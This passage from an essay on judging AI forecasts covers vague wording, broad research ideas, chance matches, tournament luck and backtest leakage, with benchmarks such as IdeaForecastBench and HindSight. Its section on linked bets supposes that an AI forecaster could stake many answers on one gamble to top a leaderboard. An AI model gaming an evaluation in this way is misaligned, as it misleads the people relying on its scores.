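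The students also gave credit to the questionnaire, which had played no part in the result. One student accepted only five statements and rated the sketch 2 out of 5, but still gave the questionnaire 4. Across the class, Forer found no significant relationship between how many statements students accepted and how they rated the questionnaire. He concluded that a minimum of agreement was enough to persuade people, and that they were more likely to make mistakes when judging a sketch as a whole than when judging its statements individually. This gives graders of AI reports a reason to score claims separately and to distrust an overall impression of accuracy.

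Three weeks after revealing the trick, Forer asked the students to recall how they had rated the sketch. Sixteen of those present had given it the top rating, and eight of them remembered giving it a lower one.

The study covered one class, whose teacher had presented the test as genuine, and people may accept claims about themselves more readily than claims about world events. But Forer also suggested a check that would work for forecasts. When a nightclub handwriting analyst told him that clients confirmed the readings, Forer replied that a psychologist could get as much confirmation from a "blindfold" reading, made without looking at the handwriting. An evaluator could similarly give the judge some claims written about another country or year and count how many pass.

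### What "serious possibility" meant

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies issued an estimate concluding that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for it, recalled what followed in a 1964 essay for the CIA, *Words of Estimative Probability*. The head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for, and Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who, like his colleagues, had understood it to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the text, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

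They had all agreed to the sentence with different probabilities in mind. No attack took place in 1951, so a forecast of 20 percent would have earned a Brier score of 0.04 and a forecast of 80 percent a score of 0.64. Anyone grading the estimate afterwards could have chosen either. A follow-up estimate that year, *NIE 29 1* (1951), repeated the phrase without giving a number.

The problem went beyond this board. In a CIA survey of how analysts and policy officers understood such expressions, 80 percent of the analysts came within ten points of the most common answer for "highly likely", but only 49 percent did for "serious possibility". *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models express doubt, cites experiments in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17 to 89 percent. People also take the same expression to mean a higher probability when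 the event is common, so a word's meaning may change from one sentence of a report to the next.

Using a language model to translate the words into numbers may not solve this. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), earlier research found that models translate probability words much as people do, but that beliefs about the statement distort a model's translation considerably more than a person's. A model that believes an event happened might therefore read "a fair chance" as a higher probability than the writer intended.

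Kent's remedy was a chart that assigned probabilities to a few expressions. "Almost certain" meant 93 percent, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" meant 75 percent, give or take about 12. Some colleagues pinned the chart to their office walls, but others laughed at it, and he gave up trying to get the agencies to adopt a strict vocabulary.

### Scoring vague forecasts after they are written

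In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) tried to score fourteen documents on international politics whose writers had followed no such chart: nine from the private intelligence company Stratfor, three from the defence publisher Jane's, and two US National Intelligence Estimates. One Stratfor forecast gave an Iranian cleric "a fair chance" of entering an important assembly. Another expected the crisis over Iran's nuclear programme to end with Tehran "backing down", but a negotiated settlement might or might not count as backing down.

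In this method, someone first extracts every unconditional forecast from a document and keeps the original wording, however vague. Experienced readers then write down the probability they think the document conveys for each forecast, regardless of their own beliefs, and the researchers average their answers. Next, other people check whether each event happened. They see neither the document nor the readers' answers, and their list of events doesn't show whether the author expected each one. Finally, the researchers score the averaged probabilities as if the author had stated them.

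The fourteen documents contained 237 forecasts. The readers agreed fairly well about probabilities, with a correlation of 0.70, although one reader's numbers averaged 71 percent and another's 62 percent. Vagueness about events was harder to deal with. When two raters both reached a verdict on whether an event had happened, they agreed 79 percent of the time. The researchers accepted a single rater's verdict if nobody contradicted it, but 50 forecasts still had no usable verdict. One of these was that Turkey would eliminate a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq. The readers' probabilities for it were 30, 50 and 70 percent, and the two raters disagreed about whether it had happened.

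Lehner and colleagues could score 187 forecasts. The inferred probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, with an average gap of 11 percentage points between the probability and the share of events that happened. But they did not distinguish well between events that happened, which had an average probability of 74 percent, and events that didn't, which averaged 52 percent. Lehner and colleagues attribute this to what forecasters choose to write about. Forecasters leave out obvious matters and prefer to describe what they think will happen, so 61 percent of the scored forecasts had probabilities between 70 and 90 percent.

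The readers saw eleven of the documents only years later, so they may have known how events turned out. Lehner and colleagues compared these with three documents read near the start of the forecast period and found no sign that hindsight had improved the scores. Forecasts from the three documents read early were better at separating events that happened from those that did not. This is only modestly reassuring because the two sets of documents differed. One of the three, on Sudan in 2011, contained fourteen events that the readers thought very unlikely and that did not happen, which would make any set of forecasts seem good at telling the two apart.

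Readers may also substitute their own opinions for the author's. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, a 2018 study by Stastny and Lehner, used a related method in which five analysts gave their own forecasts before inferring what an intelligence report implied. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, reanalysed the data and found a correlation of 0.52 between the analysts' own forecasts and the ones they inferred. The analysts who forecast best also inferred the most accurate forecasts from the reports, so a report's score could depend on who read it. The 2012 study did not ask readers for their own forecasts first, which may have reduced the problem but can't have removed it.

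### Forecasts with numbers attached beforehand

A Canadian intelligence unit avoided the guesswork about probabilities by attaching numbers to its forecasts in internal versions of its reports, such as 9 out of 10 for "almost certain". It removed the numbers before sending the reports to readers. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) studied reports that fifteen analysts working on the Middle East and Africa had written between 2005 and 2011. Two outside experts later determined what had happened, and agreed on 90 percent of the 50 forecasts that both checked.

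The 1,514 forecasts in the main analysis had a Brier score of 0.074. Using the overall frequency as the probability for every event would have scored 0.240. The forecasts explained 76 percent of the variation in outcomes, compared with 28 percent for the probabilities inferred by Lehner and colleagues. Calibration was almost the same in the two studies. The gap in explanatory power can't all be due to vague wording, because the analysts and events were different and the Canadian unit recorded many forecasts of things it thought unlikely. But Mandel and Barnes did have the advantage of scoring the unit's own probabilities rather than inferred ones.

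Even in this unit, almost a third of the 2,315 unconditional forecasts were impossible to score. There were 372 with no number because they relied on words such as "could" and "might", which the unit considered too imprecise. Another 381 had unclear outcomes, usually because the analyst had not defined the event sharply enough.

Leaving out so many forecasts could have made the score look better than it should. Mandel and Barnes therefore added them back, using 0.5 for a missing probability and values between 0 and 1 for unclear outcomes. The Brier score rose to 0.090 with the unclear outcomes included, and to 0.097 in the check on forecasts without numbers. This test is fairly lenient, because a forecast of an outcome counted as 0.5 can receive a penalty of at most 0.25, whereas a confident forecast that is plainly wrong can receive almost 1.

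Converting verbal probabilities into fixed numbers can also work. Mandel and Barnes (2017) did this in a follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, and again found very good calibration, but they could code only 2,013 of the 3,622 forecasts.

### Broad research ideas and later papers

AI-generated research ideas come with neither probabilities nor a defined event, so their breadth can affect the score more. IdeaForecastBench, a September 2026 test by Li and colleagues, matches models' research ideas to later papers. It covers 52 machine learning topics at twelve monthly cutoffs, for a total of 624 episodes of five ideas each. Each episode has an average of 313 later papers, and each paper can earn credit for only one idea.

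The main results are for older models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and two small versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (7B and 14B). Given a one-paragraph summary of recent papers, GPT-4.1 produced at least one successful idea in 75.6 percent of episodes, and the two Qwen2.5 models did so in 94.9 and 95.4 percent.

Li and colleagues suspected that Qwen2.5's ideas might simply be easier to match. They had GPT-4.1-mini rate a sample of 832 ideas without showing it any later papers, whether each idea had succeeded, or which system had written it. Each idea could get up to 3 points each for how specific its problem, method and setting were, and up to 3 for how testable it was. Subtracting the total from 12 gives a breadth rating, with 12 for the broadest ideas. The rating is based on wording, so it is only a proxy for breadth as a probability. No people rated the ideas, and GPT-4.1-mini was also the main judge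 of matches, so a quirk in how it processes ideas could affect both results.

With the summary method, GPT-4.1's ideas had an average breadth of 3.58, compared with 6.58 and 6.48 for the Qwen2.5 models. The Qwen2.5 models' ideas were also broader with every other method. There is a regular pattern between the breadth ratings and the share of ideas that earned credit. The table leaves out a method that often produced fewer than five ideas.

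| What the system worked from | GPT-4.1: breadth, share credited | Qwen2.5-7B: breadth, share credited | Qwen2.5-14B: breadth, share credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent abstracts | 1.08, 14.9% | 3.87, 17.3% | 3.48, 20.1% |
| Papers selected for relevance | 1.87, 25.7% | 5.04, 33.8% | 5.62, 39.6% |
| Notes on older papers plus recent abstracts | 2.50, 26.7% | 5.60, 41.2% | 5.90, 44.0% |
| One-paragraph summary | 3.58, 29.7% | 6.58, 52.8% | 6.48, 55.3% |

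For each model, the methods that produced broader ideas also earned more credit. Among individual ideas, the match rate rose with breadth, from 0.205 for the narrowest (rated below 3) to 0.229 and 0.347 in the middle groups and 0.406 for the broadest (rated 7 or more). Qwen2.5's ideas also had more papers that could have earned them credit. The judge accepted an average of 1.47 or 1.64 of the ten papers most similar to each Qwen2.5 idea from the summary method, against 0.57 for GPT-4.1.

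But breadth can't be the whole explanation. The correlation between breadth and success for individual ideas was only 0.17. The system that Li and colleagues had trained for the task produced the broadest ideas, with an average rating of 7.98, but only 17.1 percent of them earned credit. GPT-4.1 with the summary method and Qwen2.5-14B with recent abstracts had about the same breadth, but 29.7 percent of GPT-4.1's ideas earned credit, compared with 20.1 percent of Qwen2.5-14B's. GPT-4.1 may forecast better when breadth is equal, or the summary method may just be better.

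Li and colleagues cannot say how much of Qwen2.5's lead is due to breadth. GPT-4.1 wrote few ideas as broad as Qwen2.5's typical ones, and Qwen2.5 wrote few as narrow as GPT-4.1's, so a comparison at equal breadth would rest on a handful of ideas. Differences between topics and methods could also account for part of the link between breadth and success. Li and colleagues recommend writing a narrow and a broad version of the same idea and judging both against the same papers, which nobody has yet done with this test.

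They tried a stricter matching rule, which required the highest mark for how specifically a paper carries out the idea. Under this rule, the lead of Qwen2.5-7B over GPT-4.1 with the summary method shrank only from 19.2 to 16.3 percentage points, and Qwen2.5-14B still led by 18.1 points. Breadth could still have contributed to these leads, because the mark describes the fit between an idea and one particular paper. A paper can easily match every detail of an idea that specifies very little. For example, "Use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning" could get full marks when matched with any of dozens of papers.

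The judge's instructions call for a low mark when an idea is generic enough to fit loosely, but different judges seem to apply the highest mark differently. For a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, the stricter rule cut the share of episodes with a success from 53 to 5 percent when GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, and from 50 to 19 percent with another judge.

Human judgement isn't a firm standard either. For an earlier version of the test, eight members of the research team labelled pairs of ideas and papers without seeing the model judge's verdicts. Their agreement with each other was 0.135, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team estimated that people would have confirmed only 46 percent of the matches the model judge accepted. The people had much briefer instructions than the model, so these figures don't show whether the people or the model were right.

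### When a vague statement is useful

Many vague statements have a purpose other than forecasting. In scenario planning, for example, an organization describes several incompatible futures and asks how its plans would hold up in each. A manufacturer that imagines a canal closing may discover that it has only one supplier, which is worth knowing even if the canal never closes. At most one of the scenarios can happen, so the planners haven't failed when most of them don't.

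Kent defended a similar use of the word "possible". He thought analysts should use it, without adding "serious" or "distinct", for important events that are neither certain nor impossible and for which nobody has enough evidence to give odds. The word would alert the reader that the event needs a contingency plan. He warned that readers would stop paying attention if analysts did this with trivial matters. When policymakers demanded figures that nobody could estimate, his office sometimes supplied them as "assumptions for planning", and it once printed a warning in red across the tables in case someone separated them from the text.

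Some people have also argued against requiring precision. One of Kent's colleagues accused him of giving language "a bogus precision". Kent himself began with eleven levels of probability but cut them to five because he decided that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. Some of the forecasters who spoke to Lehner and colleagues felt that numbers misled readers by suggesting too much precision. *Precision of Sets of Forecasts* makes a similar point about track records, arguing that if a forecaster's probabilities are given beyond a certain precision, the extra digits are only noise.

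Limited precision is a good reason not to write "63.7 percent", but a weak reason to give no number at all. The expected Brier penalty rises only with the square of the gap between the forecaster's belief and the reported probability, so rounding to the nearest ten percent adds at most 0.0025. Someone who can only narrow a probability to between 50 and 80 percent can report 65 percent and add at most 0.0225. With "serious possibility", scores could differ by 0.60 depending on how the phrase was read.

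The forecasters have a stronger objection to precise events, which is that a question about whether a government signed an agreement by June could entirely miss what "backing down" conveys, that the government accepted something worse than it wanted. An author can keep the phrase and add a question with a checkable answer, provided they write the question before the outcome.

Without such a question, fairness requires treating both outcomes alike. Someone who writes "a cyberattack on the network can't be ruled out" loses no credit if no attack occurs, so they shouldn't gain any if one does. We can still ask whether a warning told its readers something new, whether they changed their plans, and whether the change was worth its cost. Suppose the electricity company bought a spare transformer because the January report had mentioned that transformer failures could cause blackouts. That warning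 may have saved the district several days without power, but it still wouldn't count as a successful forecast.

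## Selective matching and the successes that chance supplies

Even narrow, precise claims can get undeserved credit if there are enough of them. Suppose an AI system writes a risk report containing 50 claims, each with an independent 5 percent chance of coming true by luck. The chance that all 50 fail is 0.95 to the 50th power, or about 8 percent, so the chance of at least one hit is about 92 percent. The average is 2.5 hits. Someone who quotes only the best hit can find a good example in almost any report of this length, even if the system has no foresight.

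### More events for each claim

That calculation gives each claim one way to come true. In practice, a judge often searches a year of news for anything that fits. If 20 independent events could each fulfil a claim, with a chance of 1 percent apiece, the claim misses only if all 20 fail to fit:

chance of a match = 1 − (1 − 0.01)²⁰ = 18 percent

Fifty such claims will collect about nine hits on average. The number keeps rising as the search gets longer:

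| Events the judge may match to each claim | Chance that a claim finds a match | Average lucky hits among 50 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 18% | 9.1 |
| 100 | 63% | 31.7 |
| 300 | 95% | 47.5 |

The chance that a given event fits a given claim is the same in every row, so the judge could be equally strict throughout. The judge also seldom records how many events they considered, and if they stopped at the first good match, they may honestly not know.

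A test can also allow many claims for each event. In *Sci-Reasoning* (2026), language models saw the earlier papers behind each of 77 prominent machine-learning papers and proposed ten ideas. A model succeeded if GPT-5.2, itself one of the four models tested, judged that any of the ten matched the real paper. If each idea had a 5 percent chance of matching by accident, and the ideas were independent, the chance of at least one match would be about 40 percent. The researchers call their measure conservative because an idea that matches nothing may still be a valid direction for research. That is fair if the aim is to find out whether models have good ideas, but the measure is generous as a test of foresight.

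### Claims and events that are linked

The claims in a single report seldom succeed or fail independently. Suppose the 50 claims are really ten ideas, each restated five times, so that all five restatements come true or none do. The average is still 2.5 hits, but hits now come in groups of five. The chance of at least one hit falls from 92 to 40 percent, while the chance of ten or more rises from about 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 12. Two lucky guesses could produce ten hits, which an evaluator who assumed independence would treat as overwhelming evidence of foresight.

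Links between events also change the average. If the 20 events that could fulfil a claim are all consequences of the same war, and either all happen or none do, the claim's probability of a match is 1 percent instead of 18. If no two of the events can both happen, as when each is a different candidate winning the same office, the probability is 20 percent, the maximum for 20 events that each have a 1 percent chance. Depending on the links, 50 claims could average anywhere from 0.5 to 10 lucky hits.

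### Estimating the chance rate by shuffling

Nobody knows the chance that a given event fits a given claim, or how closely the events are linked. An evaluator can avoid guessing these values by extending Forer's "blindfold" check to every claim and counting how many claims match events they were not about.

Suppose a system writes a report on shipping every month for a year, making 50 claims in total. A judge who doesn't know which month each report covered compares every report with the news of all twelve months, using the same rule for all 144 comparisons. The reports score 14 hits against the months they actually covered. A computer then reassigns the reports to months at random 999 times, each time adding up the hits the judge found for those pairs. The shuffled reports average nine hits, and they score at least 14 in 80 of the shuffles. The system therefore has about five more hits than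 expected by chance, and chance alone would produce at least 14 hits about 8 percent of the time, counting the real assignment as one of 1,000.

The shuffled hit rate also measures how broad the claims are. A prediction that "freight rates will fluctuate" comes true every month, so it adds as much to the shuffled total as to the real one, and the system gets no credit for it.

Shuffling whole reports keeps linked claims together, so the shuffled hits cluster as the real ones do. Deadlines have to move too. "By 31 March" should become "within a month", or the claim will fail in every other month simply because the date doesn't fit. If the reports mention winter storms, the evaluator should swap Januaries with other Januaries so that the system doesn't get credit just for predicting winter storms in winter.

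Shuffling among topics is an easier test to pass. An idea about image generation will seldom match a paper about factual errors in chatbots, so the shuffled rate will be low, and any system that stays on its topic will beat it. To test whether a system predicted where a topic was going, the evaluator has to keep the topic the same and change the period. Sealed forecasts need the same kind of comparison, because a seal shows when a claim was made but not how likely it was to match something by chance.

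### Research ideas and 27,589 later papers

*HindSight*, the March 2026 test that matches research ideas to later papers, shows how much a match rate depends on the search behind it. Its author, Bo Jiang, had the language model Llama-3.3-70B write 200 ideas on ten AI topics. For half of them, the model started from a published paper and could look up others from before June 2023, while for the other half it received only the topic's name and a general instruction. Jiang then compared every idea with 27,589 papers published between June 2023 and December 2025.

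A program converted each idea and paper into a list of numbers representing its content, found the 20 papers closest to each idea, and accepted those with a similarity of at least 0.96, where 1 is the maximum. Each idea received the score of its best match. A paper could score up to 0.6 for citations and another 0.4 for appearing at a leading conference. Of the ideas from the system with literature search, 81 percent matched at least one paper, compared with 42 percent of those from the system without it. The average scores were 0.297 with search and 0.119 without.

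With so many papers, a 1 in 50,000 chance of matching any given one would be enough to produce a match rate of 42 percent if the papers were independent. They aren't, because papers cluster around popular subjects, and an idea in a crowded area tends to match many at once. The system without search averaged 3.3 matches per idea, yet 58 percent of its ideas had none.

The match rates depend largely on the similarity threshold. Most similarities between these texts fall between 0.91 and 0.98, so a small change in the threshold adds or removes many matches. At 0.93 or below, nearly every idea from either system matches something, and the average score with literature search is only 1.1 times the score without it. At 0.965 it is 3.8 times as high. Jiang chose 0.96 after examining these results, because it separated the two systems well and left enough matches to analyse. The system with literature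 search scored higher at every threshold he reported, but the size of its lead depends on the threshold, and the 81 percent match rate would have been close to 100 percent under a looser one.

Another problem is that the model's stated knowledge cutoff is December 2023, six months after the date meant to separate past from future. Jiang describes the six months as a safety margin against leakage, but a safety margin would require the model's knowledge to end before the test period began. The model may have been trained on papers from the first fifth of that period. Those papers could account for more than a fifth of the credit, since they had the longest time to collect citations. One of Jiang's examples of a successful idea, an adapter for controlling image generation, matched the IP-Adapter paper, which came out in August 2023 and had 1,397 citations.

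The two systems used the same model, papers and threshold, so a lenient rule can't by itself explain why one did so much better. Starting from real papers evidently makes a model's ideas resemble later papers more closely. But an idea built on a 2022 paper about image adapters would probably resemble other papers from 2022 as well. Looking up the literature may also have led the model to draw on later work in its training data.

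Jiang could check the first possibility by matching the same ideas to papers from before June 2023. If literature search had just as large a lead on those papers, it would be helping the model produce ideas that resemble work in the field, and the lead would not be evidence of foresight. *HindSight* has neither this baseline nor a shuffled one, so nobody can tell how many of the 81 matches would have occurred by chance.

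The lack of a baseline also affects another of Jiang's conclusions. A second language model rated the ideas and gave the two systems almost the same overall marks, 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Among the ideas written with literature search, those it rated as more novel tended to score lower in *HindSight*, with a correlation of −0.29. Jiang infers that such judges overrate ideas that merely sound novel. They may well do so, but matching by similarity would produce the same pattern even if the judge rated novelty correctly, because an unusual idea has few close matches. Jiang acknowledges that the test favours conformity. *HindSight* also gave zero to many grand, vague proposals, whereas broader ideas matched more often in the test by Li and colleagues. An evaluator therefore can't take the rate of chance matches from a test with a different matching rule.

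### Counting every prediction

People who judge a forecaster by well-known successes don't know how many predictions the forecaster made. Australian Skeptics, an organization that investigates paranormal claims, spent twelve years tracking down psychics' predictions. Its chief investigator, Richard Saunders, and a team of volunteers collected 3,811 that more than 200 psychics and astrologers had published in Australia between 2000 and 2020. Saunders told Eggo, in *Richard Saunders, on testing nearly 4,000 psychic predictions*, that he had gone through twenty years of magazines page by page. He also used archived copies of websites, in case anyone had changed a prediction afterwards.

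According to Australian Skeptics' *Psychic project full results released*, 11 percent of the predictions were correct and 53 percent were wrong. Another 19 percent were too vague to judge, and 15 percent described things anyone would have expected, such as earthquakes in Japan. The team could not determine what had happened for the remaining 2 percent.

*The Great Australian Psychic Prediction Project* (Palmer, 2022) describes a 2006 web page on which two of the psychics, Kerry Kulkens and her daughter Sarah, listed 176 of their own predictions and counted about 75 percent as having come true. The successes they claimed included "the start of major Earth changes" and the use of anti-gravity to lift heavy objects.

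The choice of denominator changes the success rate even when the number of hits stays the same. Palmer, one of the volunteers, leaves out the expected, vague and unknown predictions and finds that 83 percent of the rest were wrong. The other 17 percent were correct, compared with 11 percent when the omitted predictions are counted. Both figures are accurate, but a psychic who switched from firm predictions to vague ones would raise the 17 percent without getting more predictions right.

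The complete list also shows why some psychics seemed better than others. *The Great Australian Psychic Prediction Project* (Honeychurch, 2021) reports that the highest scores were around 33 percent and usually belonged to people who got one prediction right out of three. If every prediction had an 11 percent chance of being correct, about 30 percent of people who made three would score at least that well. With the same odds, someone who made 277 predictions, as the psychic Georgina Walker did, would have almost no chance of reaching 33 percent.

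A list of predictions leaves out the events that nobody predicted, so the team also listed ten major events for each year. Palmer reports that the psychics had predicted none of these roughly 210 events, which included the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami and the Covid-19 pandemic.

The project has its own weaknesses. The judges were all sceptics who knew what had happened, and they settled disagreements by discussion. Saunders told Eggo that a team of psychics would probably have found much better results. But some of the team's decisions were generous. They accepted a prediction that the Australian cricket team would do "very well" on tour, which Palmer considers a coin toss.

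For comparison, the project had volunteers make educated guesses in 2016, and 27 percent of these were correct. Counting the psychics' "expected" predictions as correct would raise their rate to 26 percent, so most of the gap could come from how often each group said something obvious, and psychics aren't necessarily worse than ordinary people at predicting.

### Choosing the forecaster afterwards

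An evaluator who counts every forecast a system made can still be misled if they heard of the system because it had done well. There are now many AI forecasters, and the people who run them can choose which results to publicize.

Luck has a large effect on scores in tournaments with the usual number of questions. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, compares a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event with one who is always 10 percentage points off. When the true probabilities are 50 percent, the worse forecaster has a 16 percent chance of getting the better score over 100 questions, and a 2 percent chance over 400. If 20 rivals are each 10 points off, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them beats the perfect forecaster is 97 percent over 100 questions and 33 percent over 400.

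Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a tournament with 100 questions and 300 contestants. The best contestant was nearly perfect, and the typical errors of the others ranged evenly up to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often someone around 100th in true accuracy, and the most accurate contestants never won. The best forecasters give nearly the same probabilities, so their scores are nearly equal. Less accurate contestants' forecasts vary more, and a few of these contestants score better because, by luck, most of their errors are toward the actual outcomes.

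The result depends on the best contestants being very accurate. When Aldous made everyone's errors 15 points larger, better forecasters were more likely to win, although winners still came from well down the ranking. He also assumed that contestants make independent errors, but real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction. A comparison between two contestants chosen beforehand is much more reliable. In his model, someone with a typical error of 10 points beats someone with a typical error of 15 points 78 percent of the time.

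MacKay's rule of thumb for comparing two forecasters is that if their probabilities typically differ by 10 points, a gap of more than 0.02 in their average Brier scores over 100 questions is unlikely to be luck. He applied this rule to a World Cup forecasting tournament he had won in 2010 against colleagues in his mathematics department. He had beaten the runner-up, who copied the bookmakers' odds, by 0.002.

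The rule is too lenient if one of the two is the best of a group. Suppose a developer enters ten equally good versions of a bot, and luck typically moves each version's average score up or down by about 0.01. The top scorer will, on average, look 0.015 better than it is. If the developer deletes the other nine from the leaderboard, or never mentions them, readers cannot correct for this.

Lucky winners usually do worse in a second tournament. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that a bot from the startup Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest of about fifty questions. Partway through the summer cup, the company's Preseen-Chestnut bot was 40th, while two humans and two other bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again. Their repeated high ranking is some evidence of skill, since few contestants would reach the top ten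 twice by chance.

### Linked bets

A forecaster can also improve its chances of coming first by basing many of its answers on a single gamble. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, by Daniel Paleka and colleagues, gives the example of a system answering questions in September 2024 about US politics in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election. An honest forecaster averages over both outcomes. A forecaster that treats one candidate's victory as certain will do badly on dozens of questions if that candidate loses, but will probably top the leaderboard if the candidate wins.

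Paleka and colleagues work through a simplified version with coins. Someone secretly tosses a fair coin to decide whether a whole series of later tosses will favour heads or tails, by two to one. One forecaster always gives heads a probability of 2/3, another always says 1/3, and the honest one says 1/2, which is correct given what anyone knows. They use a logarithmic score, but the Brier score puts the forecasters in the same order:

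| Forecast for heads | Expected Brier score if the series favours heads | If it favours tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.278 |
| 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The honest forecaster has the best score on average but finishes first in only about 4 percent of 100-toss contests, because one of the gamblers is nearly always ahead. A proper score rewards honesty when forecasters want a good score, but not necessarily when they want to finish first. The winner of one 2022 forecasting contest admitted that he structured his answers to maximize his chance of winning.

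The gamble can happen without anyone intending it. If many models have different biases about the election, one of them is likely to be biased toward the actual result, and its score will overstate its skill. Paleka and colleagues don't know whether current AI forecasters make linked bets like these. They point out that models often give inconsistent answers to related questions, which would weaken the effect.

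Asking more questions about the same year won't help, because the election affects them too. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with a new forecast date for each, so that any one big surprise affects only one period. A gambler with even odds has a 1 in 8 chance of being right in three periods running. Testing over three periods is therefore a good safeguard when judging one system, but if 40 systems are gambling, about five will be right all three times.

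### Reported trading wins

Trading profits seem to be stronger evidence than tournament rankings, since traders risk money against people who are trying to beat them. The *Astral Codex Ten* article reports that the founder of an AI forecasting startup said his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on events. Scott Alexander, who wrote the article, believes him.

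The figure alone can't rule out luck. A trader with no skill who makes fair bets has at most a 35 in 2,000,000 chance, or about 1 in 57,000, of ever turning $35 into $2 million, however they bet. Winning sixteen double-or-nothing bets in a row would be enough. That is very unlikely for any one person, but Polymarket, another prediction market, had 1.72 million accounts between 2023 and 2025. If each had started with $35 and gambled as boldly as possible, about 30 would have reached $2 million by luck, and conference audiences would hear from those winners rather than from everyone else.

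But sixteen lucky gambles are an unlikely explanation here. Alexander says that AI traders can bet on hundreds of markets every week, and that each market can absorb only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. A fortune made from many small, separate wins is very unlikely to come from luck. The founder's trading record would show whether he made his money this way and how many other accounts and strategies he had tried. It would also show whether the system forecast events better than other traders or just found mistaken prices sooner.

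According to LeCompte in *Wisdom of a Few?*, an April 2026 paper by Roberto Gómez-Cram and colleagues did this kind of analysis for Polymarket as a whole. It compared the directions of traders' bets with random ones, much like the shuffling test for claims, and classified 3.1 percent of accounts as skilled. Only 44 percent of those were still classified as skilled in other data. Either the test had classified many lucky traders as skilled, despite being designed to filter out luck, or many traders had lost their edge.

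### When one improbable hit is enough

A narrow claim that comes true is worth far more than a broad one, so someone might argue that this counting is unnecessary when a forecaster gets something improbable right.

When an improbable claim succeeds, the relevant number is the chance that at least one claim that improbable would succeed among all those made by the forecaster, or by the group the forecaster was picked from. This chance is at most the probability of the claim multiplied by the number of claims. If a 1 in 10,000 claim comes from a list of 50, the chance is at most 1 in 200, so the success is still impressive. But we should expect to find a success like that somewhere in 20,000 pages of AI output.

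In 2001, before September, the psychic Kerry Kulkens predicted "Major American cities targeted for terrorist attacks a lot of carnage is indicated". Kulkens also predicted that year that anti-gravity would become a reality. Honeychurch singles out the terrorism prediction among those the project marked as correct, and it is eerie to read. But even if each of the 3,811 predictions had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, there would be a 98 percent chance of at least one hit, and about four hits on average.

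Her prediction named no city, date or method. The sceptics marked it as correct, but they seem not to have counted it as a prediction of the September 11 attacks, which Palmer includes among the events that no psychic predicted. If she had written that hijacked airliners would destroy the World Trade Center in September, multiplying the probability of a chance match by 3,811 would have made little difference. Several independent details, each unlikely, can make a claim so improbable that no plausible number of attempts would explain its coming true.

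Even then, a hit may come from access to the answer rather than skill at forecasting. The researchers in the Polymarket study suspected insider trading by 1,950 accounts that opened shortly before a single event and went inactive after it, according to crypto.news' *Polymarket's smart money is just 3% of users, study finds*. Someone who has read a confidential announcement can make one very specific, correct bet, but that is no reason to trust their forecasts about anything else. For an AI system, the equivalent would be an answer that had leaked into its training data or search results.

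In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue that correctly predicting an extreme event may be a sign of poor judgment. They support this with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and forecasts by professionals. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, the professional data covered three years of interest rate and inflation forecasts in the *Wall Street Journal*, and the experts with big wins against the consensus had the worst long-run records.

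Reckless forecasters predict extreme events more often, so they are overrepresented among the people who get one right. Suppose a tenth of forecasters are reckless and predict a crash 30 percent of the time, whatever the evidence. The rest are careful, and when a crash is coming, they see enough evidence to predict it only 6 percent of the time. After a crash, 36 percent of those who predicted it will be reckless. An evaluator can tell them from the careful ones by looking up what they predicted in years without a crash.

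## Backtests in which the answer was already available

People usually test AI forecasting systems on events that have already happened, so a system can get an insider's advantage by accident. In such a test, called a backtest, the system is meant to see only information from before a chosen date. Leakage occurs when later information reaches the system or the test anyway.

Leakage can occur even when a claim is exact and nobody picks it late or stretches its meaning. Suppose a developer asks a system in December to forecast, as of the previous January, whether the Suez Canal would close to all traffic for at least 24 consecutive hours by 30 June. The system searches the web and finds an insurer's guide to canal risks, dated the autumn before that January but updated after a grounding closed the canal in June. It answers 97 percent and earns a Brier score of 0.0009. That score doesn't measure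 foresight, because the updated guide gave the system access to the outcome.

Developers take this risk because waiting for new forecasts to settle is slow. Showing that a system has a small edge over a market can take hundreds of settled forecasts. A developer choosing between ten versions doesn't want to wait months when a backtest produces results the same day.

### What the model learned in training

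A model may reproduce the outcome from its training data instead of forecasting it. Instructing it to ignore that information doesn't work well, and its stated cutoff date is a poor guide to where its training data ends. *HindSight* made the further mistake of starting its test period six months before its model's stated cutoff.

Questioning a model about an event also can't establish whether the answer was in its training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, by Paleka and colleagues, describes a version of GPT-4o that gave its cutoff as October 2023. When asked when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it replied that it knew of no such meeting. When Paleka and colleagues added an instruction stating that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They can't be sure that this was leakage, because the press had discussed a November visit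 in October and the model may have guessed the day. But a tester who stopped after the first answer would have had no reason to suspect leakage.

### Questions that give away their own answers

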